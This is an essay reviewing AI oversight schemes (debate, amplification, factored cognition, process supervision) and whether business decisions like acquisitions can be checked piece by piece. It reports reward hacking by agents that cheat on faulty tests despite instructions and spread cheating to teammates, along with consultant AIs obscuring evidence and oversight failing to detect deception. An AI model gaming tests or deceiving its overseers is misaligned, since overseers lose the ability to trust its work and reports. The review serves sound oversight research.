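Debate handles the choice of product and plant well. If one debater recommends the standard product and the mass plant, which together earn 10, the other can win by pointing out that the custom product and the flexible plant would earn 14. The judge only has to compare two numbers. In amplification, a person has to think of asking about that combination, whereas in debate an opponent has a reason to look for it, even among 1,024 combinations. Irving and colleagues consider this an apparent advantage of debate, which can work even when people can't find the right question themselves.

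Debate therefore assumes only that disagreements about the work can be divided, not that the work itself can be. Suppose the first debater disputes the figure of 14. The debaters then argue about the revenue of 40 and the cost of 26, and the revenue figure may depend on what the head of the firm has learned from years of talking to customers. If the judge can't see any of that knowledge, the debate can't settle the dispute. Irving and colleagues make the same point about a coin toss, which nobody can usefully debate if the coin stays hidden.

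They also worry about judgments that combine several lines of evidence, since a debate follows only one. One debater could summarize all the evidence and let the other attack any part of the summary. This works perfectly if the considerations can simply be added up, but they aren't sure it works otherwise. They worry too that a debate might run to 100 statements when the judge can follow only three at a time.

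### Rewarding steps and limiting tasks

An overseer can reward an AI system for its final result or for each step of its reasoning. Rewarding the steps is called *process supervision*. Ought considers factored cognition a prerequisite for it, because people have to understand the steps. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the evidence for process supervision comes mainly from mathematics and programming. Process supervision works best when an overseer can verify each step separately, which is often impossible in open-ended work.

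Process supervision assumes that good work consists of steps that each look good on their own. Switching only to the custom product would cut the firm's profit from 10 to 4, so an overseer who rated each step by its effect on profit would reject that step, which is half of the best plan. An overseer who had read the whole plan could approve it, but reading the plan takes more context.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposes limiting the tasks instead. He argues that people could use many AI services, each of which delivers a bounded result with bounded resources in a bounded time, and so don't need one AI system that can do everything. To design a machine, for example, one service would discuss with customers what they want, another would turn this into technical specifications, and a third would generate and test designs. None would have the task of improving itself or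 bringing about some state of the world.

The services could still use broad knowledge. A translation system, for example, needs broad knowledge to translate well, but no goal beyond the translation. A service that estimates what acquisitions are worth could therefore read the company's whole archive. Drexler's proposal assumes that even very broad work, such as medical research, consists of distinct tasks that people and software can coordinate. It requires much less of the work to be done without context than factored cognition does.

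Drexler expects people to keep making strategic decisions. Speed matters less in strategy than in missile defense or financial trading, and a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. An executive in a hurry could scan a list of them and choose by intuition. She would keep formal authority, but much of the real authority would belong to whatever system drew up the list. Drexler warns that competition between AI developers may favor advice that appeals to people over advice that is good for them.

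### What a very large tree can solve

Irving and colleagues support debate with a result from complexity theory, the study of how much computing different problems require. They replace the human judge with a simple program, *H*, whose running time is polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. By itself, *H* can answer only fairly easy questions. If an AI system proposes an answer, *H* can also deal with questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, like a sudoku. Each further turn in a debate extends the range. The first debater can win on question *q* if

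∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) = 1

which means that there is an opening statement *x*₀ such that, whatever the opponent replies (*x*₁), there is a further statement *x*₂, and so on, that leads *H* to accept the answer. If the number of turns can also grow polynomially, debate covers a class called PSPACE. It contains every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if solving it would take longer than the age of the universe.

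For example, suppose a debater claims there are 19 primes below 64, when there are 18. She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and if her two figures add up to 19, at least one is false. Her opponent points to a false one, and she splits that half in the same way. After six splits she is defending a claim about a single number, perhaps that 63 is prime. The judge has only had to add small numbers and check whether 63 is prime. For the numbers below 2^100, the debate would take 100 splits, whereas a judge working alone would have to check about 10^30 numbers.

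The same count could be done by a tree of workers, each of whom splits a range in two and adds the two answers. Trees of polynomial depth can also solve any problem in PSPACE, so in theory amplification can solve the same problems as debate. But this tree would need about 10^30 workers at the bottom. Amplification is practical only if the model learns a shortcut, and debate is practical only if the debaters already know which half contains the error.

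Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy because it gives the debaters unlimited computing power. In the original scheme, an honest debater might have needed an exponential number of steps. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed versions in which a polynomial number is enough, even against a dishonest opponent who uses exponentially many. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that the number of places the judge has to check can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the problem's size. Neither result shows that training will produce debaters this good. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research should focus on learning, rather than on the tempting conclusion that people could supervise systems that solve any problem in PSPACE.

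A more basic difficulty for strategy is that the theorem covers questions a definite procedure would eventually answer, and nobody has such a procedure for deciding whether to buy a rival company. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that formal analyses of debate treat the human's judgments as defining what is correct. A debate could therefore show that buying the rival follows from a director's answers to many small questions, but those answers might be wrong.

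### Objections and replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the research institute MIRI, criticized amplification in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018). His main point is that a system may not be *aligned*, meaning that it tries to do what people want, even if all its parts are. He compares amplification to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, where someone who knows no Chinese follows written rules for manipulating Chinese symbols. The room can produce good Chinese, but the person inside can't use it to order the food he likes. Similarly, thousands of well-meaning workers who each see one small step can't apply their good intentions to a plan that none of them understands.

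Yudkowsky also doubted that such a system could do difficult work. He gave the example of workers who know only arithmetic, can learn algebra in a day, and stop existing when the day ends. He asked how they could ever invent Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that requires calculus. He thought they could do it only by carrying out the steps of some smarter program without understanding it, and in that case their good intentions wouldn't make the program safe.

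Christiano agreed that aligned parts aren't enough, but he argued that misalignment comes from specific optimization pressures. He planned to start with weak agents that are free of those pressures, combine them in ways that add none, and repeat. He thought that even people with little time would eventually converge on good enough answers, and he called the dispute "a disagreement about the decomposability of cognitive work". He wanted to settle it by experiment, although inventing new algorithms was then far beyond AI's abilities. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), developers now train AI systems for original mathematical research, which makes much harder experiments possible.

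Yudkowsky's point about good intentions matters for executive work even if the workers are very capable. A hundred honest specialists could each approve their part of a plan that misleads the company's customers. Someone would have to see enough of the plan to notice this and object.

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, compares a person's understanding to a meeting participant who sits quietly until a colleague suggests an idea the participant tried last week, then says it didn't work. In factored cognition, the participant presents a report and leaves before the idea comes up. In a company, a finance chief might report on next year's debt payments and leave before the others decide to delay the product that was going to pay for them.

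One reply is that a worker could spend an hour on a problem, write down everything he has figured out, and pass it on. This would still count as splitting the problem, so the disagreement would be about efficiency. His notes can cover what he knows he has learned, but they are less likely to cover knowledge that comes to mind only when somebody mentions the right thing. A better way to get that knowledge is to let others consult him again.

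AI safety researcher Rohin Shah gave the example of the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who could hear a hard problem and see at once what kind of answer it must have. *Intuition*, a post in a series on factored cognition, replies that all thinking is like this, since nobody can observe how their brain recalls a multiplication result either. This doesn't solve the problem for factored cognition, because amplification still needs a person to combine the answers, debate needs one to judge the final statement, and neither step can be split further. How much someone can do in such a step depends on talent and perhaps thousands of hours of experience. An experienced executive could bring that experience to the top of the tree of subtasks, but workers who each last 15 minutes couldn't acquire it.

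### The schemes in 2025 and 2026

Debate has received the most new theoretical work. Much of it concerns *obfuscated arguments*, which contain an error that neither debater can find. If an argument has 100 steps, each with an independent 1% chance of being wrong, there is a 63% chance that at least one is wrong, but an honest debater can't say which. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* offers a simpler game with stronger guarantees than its predecessor, but only for problems that are stable enough, which roughly means that small errors about the parts don't reverse the answer to the whole. Strategic choices that depend on several close calls may not be stable enough.

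Researchers have also begun to connect debate to practical uses. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) makes debate the basis of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses it to decide which answers to reward in training. The Australian government helped to fund *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), a collaboration with the Australian AI Safety Institute.

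Process supervision is now used mainly in reward models that score the steps of a solution. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* considers it too early to say whether process supervision or debate works better for agents in real use. Factored cognition has moved from teams of people to software. The newest tools on Ought's project page, from September 2022, help programmers split a question among several calls to a language model. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) suggests using the idea behind amplification to check AI summaries of what thousands of citizens have said, by dividing the task until a person can reliably oversee each part.

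Developers have only partly followed Drexler. Companies sell many specialized AI services, but they also give general-purpose agents whole jobs, such as running a shop. In everyday use, the overseer is often one person who reads one system's answer and decides whether to accept it. Researchers call this *consultancy*.

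## Whether executive work can be checked piece by piece

An overseer deciding whether to accept one system's answer could give each part to a different checker. This is easier than dividing the work, because the checkers don't have to think of an acquisition or design the merged company, only notice whether their part is wrong. But a checker can't see some errors without looking beyond the part that contains them, and the whole answer can be a mistake even when every part is sound.

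### One step of an argument at a time

In 2020 Ought tested piecemeal checking on arguments about film reviews. An expert read a whole review by the critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then supported the claim with smaller claims, and supported those with short quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step. Judges saw one step without the review or the rest of the argument, and estimated how likely it was to hold. An argument passed only if every step did.

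The test covered 49 of these argument trees, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. To combine the judges' estimates, Ought chose how much weight to give the most doubtful judges and how confident the judges had to be to accept a claim. At the best setting, which Ought chose after seeing the results, the judges accepted 10 true claims and 1 false one, for a precision of 0.91 (the share of accepted claims that were true) and a recall of 0.42 (the share of true claims accepted). Accepting one more false claim would have cut precision to 0.83. At another setting, precision was 0.60 and recall was 0.25.

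People who saw only the claim did no better than chance, so the steps helped. But Ought couldn't show that arguments with intermediate claims worked better than quotations alone. The low recall is also expected if every step has to pass. The trees had about four steps each, and if judges accept a sound step 80% of the time, a sound four-step argument passes only 41% of the time.

When context is limited, the most important failure is a quotation that supports a claim by itself but not in the full text. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. In the quotations, the reviewer called the activists "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which sounds like teenagers. The reviewer meant immature adults, one of whom had finished college, but the clues were scattered through the review and the second expert could quote only 200 characters. A memo to a board could mislead in the same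 way if it correctly quoted a customer who plans to stay for years but left out the part of the conversation showing that this depends on a sales manager whom the merger would remove.

Ought studied nine false claims that passed at a looser setting. Judges overlooked missing evidence in eight of them, the step was too complicated in eight, and ambiguous quotations contributed to three. For example, one claim said that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world. The smaller claims showed that the film was political and that he was glad the film was spreading, but he admired it for its artistic treatment of history. The second expert couldn't point this out, because no quotation shows that something is absent.

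Ought suggested letting the second expert explain objections in words, which would probably fix some of this. It also hoped to try larger trees and longer texts. The researcher Wei Dai, commenting on Owain Evans's *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (2020), considered the results inconclusive and couldn't find any later ones.

### From chapters to whole books

OpenAI tried something similar on much longer texts. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to summarize novels averaging over 100,000 words, although it could read only about 1,500 words at a time. The system summarized short passages, then groups of summaries, until one summary was left. People rated each summary against only the text the model was given. Collecting ratings from people who had read the whole book would have cost over 50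 times as much.

The researchers then had people read 40 popular new books in full and rate the final summaries. A little over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, but its summaries were on average much worse than human-written ones. Whole-book summaries scored lower than the summaries at any single step, because errors had built up. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand, meaning for a dance, and the model reported a marriage proposal. A checker with only that passage might have approved the summary. Wu and colleagues also pointed to themes such as growing resentment, whose individual signs are too small to mention in a chapter's summary. The customer whose late orders looked harmless one year at a time is a similar case.

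Models can now read a whole novel at once, so they no longer have to work from summaries of summaries, but they don't always use the text well. In *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026) had two models from 2025 summarize 25 classics, both from the full text and from memory. The full text usually produced a more complete summary. But for *Ulysses* and *The Count of Monte Cristo*, the summaries from memory were sometimes better, and one model left out parts of *The Divine Comedy* even with the whole poem in its context.

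Finding mistakes in a summary is closer to an overseer's job. *LongNovel* (2026) tests this with 600 summaries, half of which contain errors. On the longest texts, about 100,000 tokens, the best model classified 83% of summaries correctly after reading the whole text. The study also had two models check each summary piece by piece against the most relevant passages and reject it if any piece failed. On texts of 64,000 tokens, this cut DeepSeek-V3's accuracy from 68% to 51%, about the same as guessing. GPT-5.2 went from 81% to 83%, a difference of two summaries. Each additional piece is another chance for a false alarm, so piecemeal checking does the most harm when the checker is unreliable.

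It may work better to give each checker all the evidence but only some of the questions. Akinwande, Kolter and Nayebi (2026), in *Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation*, had Claude Opus 4.8 grade an attempt to reproduce a research paper against 116 requirements. When it judged them all at once, its agreement with experts was 0.60, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Letting it think longer didn't help. When several copies each saw the complete submission but judged only some of the requirements, agreement rose to 0.79. On legal work, where contracts were typically 34,000 tokens long, the same change raised agreement from 0.61 to 0.66.

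Splitting further wasn't always better. In one comparison, copies that judged 32 requirements each scored 0.86, while copies that judged only one scored 0.73 and read about 23 times as much text in total. On 22 questions about clinical trials, splitting helped only the weakest model. These results support dividing an overseer's questions among several checkers, but not limiting what each checker can see. A board could apply them by having every director read the whole file on an acquisition and answer a few of the questions about it.

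### Errors that nobody can find

Even an overseer with the whole file may know that an argument is wrong without being able to say where. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, reports that when people debated physics questions in front of human judges, some arguments were obfuscated, with errors that neither debater could find.

Their simplest example is a huge number that is known to have prime factors, although nobody has found them. A dishonest debater argues that it has none, because there are none below some number X and none above it. One of these two statements must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without finding a factor. The dishonest debater can likewise claim that the honest argument must contain a mistake somewhere. A judge who picks one step to check will always find it correct in the honest argument and almost always find it correct in the dishonest one.

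In this example, the judge could learn that one kind of argument is more trustworthy than the other. Barnes and Christiano worry more about cases where an expert's confidence comes from experience. Someone who has worked on a hundred takeovers may be right to be 90% sure that this one will fail, yet be unable to write out reasons that a newcomer could check one by one. Barnes and Christiano believe many important decisions can't be justified by arguments small enough or robust enough to check this way. Their experiments were about physics, so their view is an informed guess when applied to executive decisions.

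Training a system on individual steps doesn't remove the problem. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) points out that a system rewarded for every correct step can earn 99% of the possible reward on 100-step plans even though most of those plans contain a mistake.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes which debater has to find the error. One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, says how likely each is to be true. The prover then has to pick an estimate and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that point until it reaches something a person can judge. If neither side can find a mistake, the estimator wins. An obfuscated argument therefore doesn't help the prover, because the estimator can give all its steps low probabilities and the prover can't show which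 of them is too low.

The method has a price, which is that some correct arguments lose too. A prover can count on winning only with a stable argument, one whose conclusion survives small errors about its parts. Nobody can tell a correct unstable argument from a false one under these rules, so the debate rejects both. (An early version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and some of the researchers later corrected it.)

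*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* gives an example about research papers that also applies to customers. Suppose buying a rival pays off only if most of its 99 large customers stay, and the first debater names 66 who will. If the conclusion is false, at most 49 will stay, so at least 17 of the 66 names are wrong. Checking ten names at random will find a wrong one about 96% of the time. But if the debater names only 50 customers, a single wrong name could reverse the conclusion, so the opponent would have to check all 50. Under the paper's rules, the opponent can object that the argument is too sensitive, and the first debater loses even if all 50 names are right. A plan that fails if any one of 50 assumptions is false is just as sensitive.

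The paper proves that no debate can do fundamentally better on such problems if it treats human judgment as a black box that answers questions. Some sound strategies will therefore always fail the check.

Uncertain answers are also hard to combine. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that existing methods can't recombine the probabilities of events that depend on one another. Suppose one specialist correctly gives an 80% chance that the rival's engineers will stay, and another correctly gives the same chance that the merger will save money. The chance of both is 64% if the two are independent. It could be as low as 60% if the savings drive engineers away, or as high as 80% if both depend on the same thing, such as a good manager. Neither specialist can tell from their own part of the work how the two outcomes are related.

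*Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) found that contradictions are common when each AI component sees only part of a problem. The components' combined probabilities broke the basic rules of probability in 33% to 94% of cases. For example, one component might give a deal a 70% chance of closing by June while another gives it a 60% chance of closing by December. Asking another model to combine the answers either failed or made things worse. A mathematical correction removed the contradictions, but it works only if somebody has stated how the questions are related.

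### Safe parts and unsafe wholes

A good plan also has to be honest and safe, and people who check it piece by piece can miss whether it is. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes an experiment in which giving people subtasks helped them answer factual questions but failed completely when they had to detect deception. People could tell from the pieces what a conversation was about, but not whether the AI assistant in it was behaving suspiciously. This resembles Yudkowsky's objection that honest workers can't apply their good intentions to a plan none of them understands.

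Software components can also pass their own tests and still do harm together, which *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) calls a *compositional safety failure*. For example, one add-on might let an AI agent read confidential merger files, and another might let it post to the company's website. In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) scanned pairs of individually safe add-ons. Only about 18% of a reviewed sample of the flagged pairs were real risks, but that still implies about 14,000 risky pairs in one public collection, all of which a scan of single add-ons would miss.

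Agents can also behave differently once they see one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test that correct code always failed. They were instructed not to cheat and to report any problem they couldn't solve. Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% of those that could see a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

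That comparison overstates the effect of the teammate, because the teams had also been told that code passing the tests would be accepted. Being told this was enough to lead 30 of 68 single agents to cheat. In a cleaner comparison with the same model, adding one accepted cheat to a team's record raised cheating from 44% to 96%. The effect also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

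Checking each piece of work gave surprisingly little protection. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw those cheats also cheated, because the rejected work stayed where they could read it. A warning from an honest agent helped much more if it came before the cheat was accepted than after.

Limiting context made cheating less likely to carry over to a new problem. After seeing a cheat accepted, agents cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that hadn't seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. So a handoff that loses useful context can also lose bad habits. The experiments show that testing each agent alone can miss how a team will behave. They don't show how often cheating would spread among agents planning an acquisition, because Vaid planted the first cheat in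 most of them and used only programming problems.

### Checking an acquisition

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists features of a task that affect how safely someone can hand it over, including how hard the result is to verify, whether its effects can be undone, how much context it needs, and how far success is a matter of preference. The table applies these features to checking the purchase of a rival.

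| Step | Can someone check it locally? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming the rival's sales | Yes | An auditor can compare them with contracts and bank records |
| Calculating a value from stated assumptions | Yes | Anyone can redo the arithmetic |
| Predicting whether the authorities will object | Partly | A lawyer can check the reasoning, but has to know which factories the buyer would keep |
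| Listing hidden liabilities | Partly | A specialist can confirm each item, but may not notice what is missing |
| Predicting whether the engineers will stay | Partly | Someone can check their contracts, but their loyalty depends on the plan for the merger |
| Making sure all the estimates assume the same plan | No | The checker has to compare them |
| Setting the highest price worth paying | No | It depends on every other estimate and on what else the firm could do with the money |
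| Keeping the bid below that price | Yes | The checker compares two numbers |
| Choosing this rival over other options | No | The best alternative may not be in the file |

A good interface can make some steps easier to check. If every specialist has to begin with a list of assumptions, a clerk can notice when two lists conflict, for example over whether the engineering departments will merge. But the clerk can't notice a conflict over an assumption that nobody thought to write down, and because a purchase is hard to undo, the firm can't rely on finding such errors afterwards.

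### Options for the rest

When nobody can check some steps locally, informed people could keep the core choices, such as which rival to buy and the most to pay. If Van den Steen is right that a few choices can guide hundreds of others, they may not have to make many decisions. But these executives would need to know the business well and keep learning about it while AI systems do most of the work. This approach also doesn't prevent problems in the lower-level work. A system could follow both choices and still mislead the executives about the rival's debts, or offer them a list of rivals that leaves out the best one.

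A fully informed system could instead make the decision and defend its reasons. This is called consultancy if the system only has to answer an overseer's questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* reports that when the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half the time, judges are less accurate than they are in a debate. With human consultants, many of the errors occurred because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. A second system that argues the other side would help, but the firm has to pay for it and give it the same information. Two copies of one model may also share a blind spot, as the two agents in Anthropic's shop did. Debate also doesn't help when a judgment rests on too many small impressions to argue about, so the overseer must either trust the judgment or reject it.

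Giving the overseer wider context deals more directly with misleading quotations and conflicting assumptions. The main drawback is the extra reading time, though an AI overseer can reduce it by dividing the questions among copies that each have the whole file. The overseer can still fail to ask the right question. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people who supervised AI agents. The participants ran tests and inspected the results, but not in the way that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on tasks where they often caught defects and on tasks where they rarely did, so an overseer's confidence is a poor sign that the check was good enough. If the overseer is an AI system, somebody has to check it too.

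Tomašev and colleagues propose delegating only work that someone can verify. Under their rule, *contract-first decomposition*, a system keeps splitting a task until a test, a proof or some other method can confirm the result of each piece, and it can assign some pieces to people. Tomašev and colleagues accept that the overhead of negotiating and verifying the pieces may exceed the value of small, routine tasks. They also say that for very important tasks, monitoring an AI system may cost more than having a person do the job.

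The rule would work well for confirming the rival's sales. But splitting a subjective question doesn't always make it verifiable. For example, the question of the highest price worth paying can be split into fifty facts that anyone can check and one judgment about how to weigh them, which is as hard to verify as the original question. Verifying the pieces also doesn't catch harm that comes from combining them. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes a variant that saves human effort by giving people only the subtasks where a model has low confidence. That would miss confident mistakes, such as when the coordinator took a book for a film.

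Finally, a developer could accept weaker performance and build systems that act only on plans people can check step by step. How much the developer loses by doing this depends on how bad the mistakes are. Suppose each of Ought's film claims were a deal that earned $10 million if the claim was true and lost $10 million if it was false. The strict setting, which accepted 10 true claims and 1 false one, would earn $90 million. The looser setting, which accepted 12 true claims and 9 false ones, would earn $30 million. If each false claim lost only $1 million, the looser setting would earn more, $111 million against $99 million.

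Strict checking therefore makes most sense for the decisions that could do the most damage, but in this example it turned down 14 of the 24 good deals, worth $140 million. A firm would rarely find out what it had missed, but it would notice if competitors that checked less strictly grew faster, and it might be tempted to relax the rule. Strict checking also let one bad deal through, and accepting only checkable plans doesn't show the firm which one it is.
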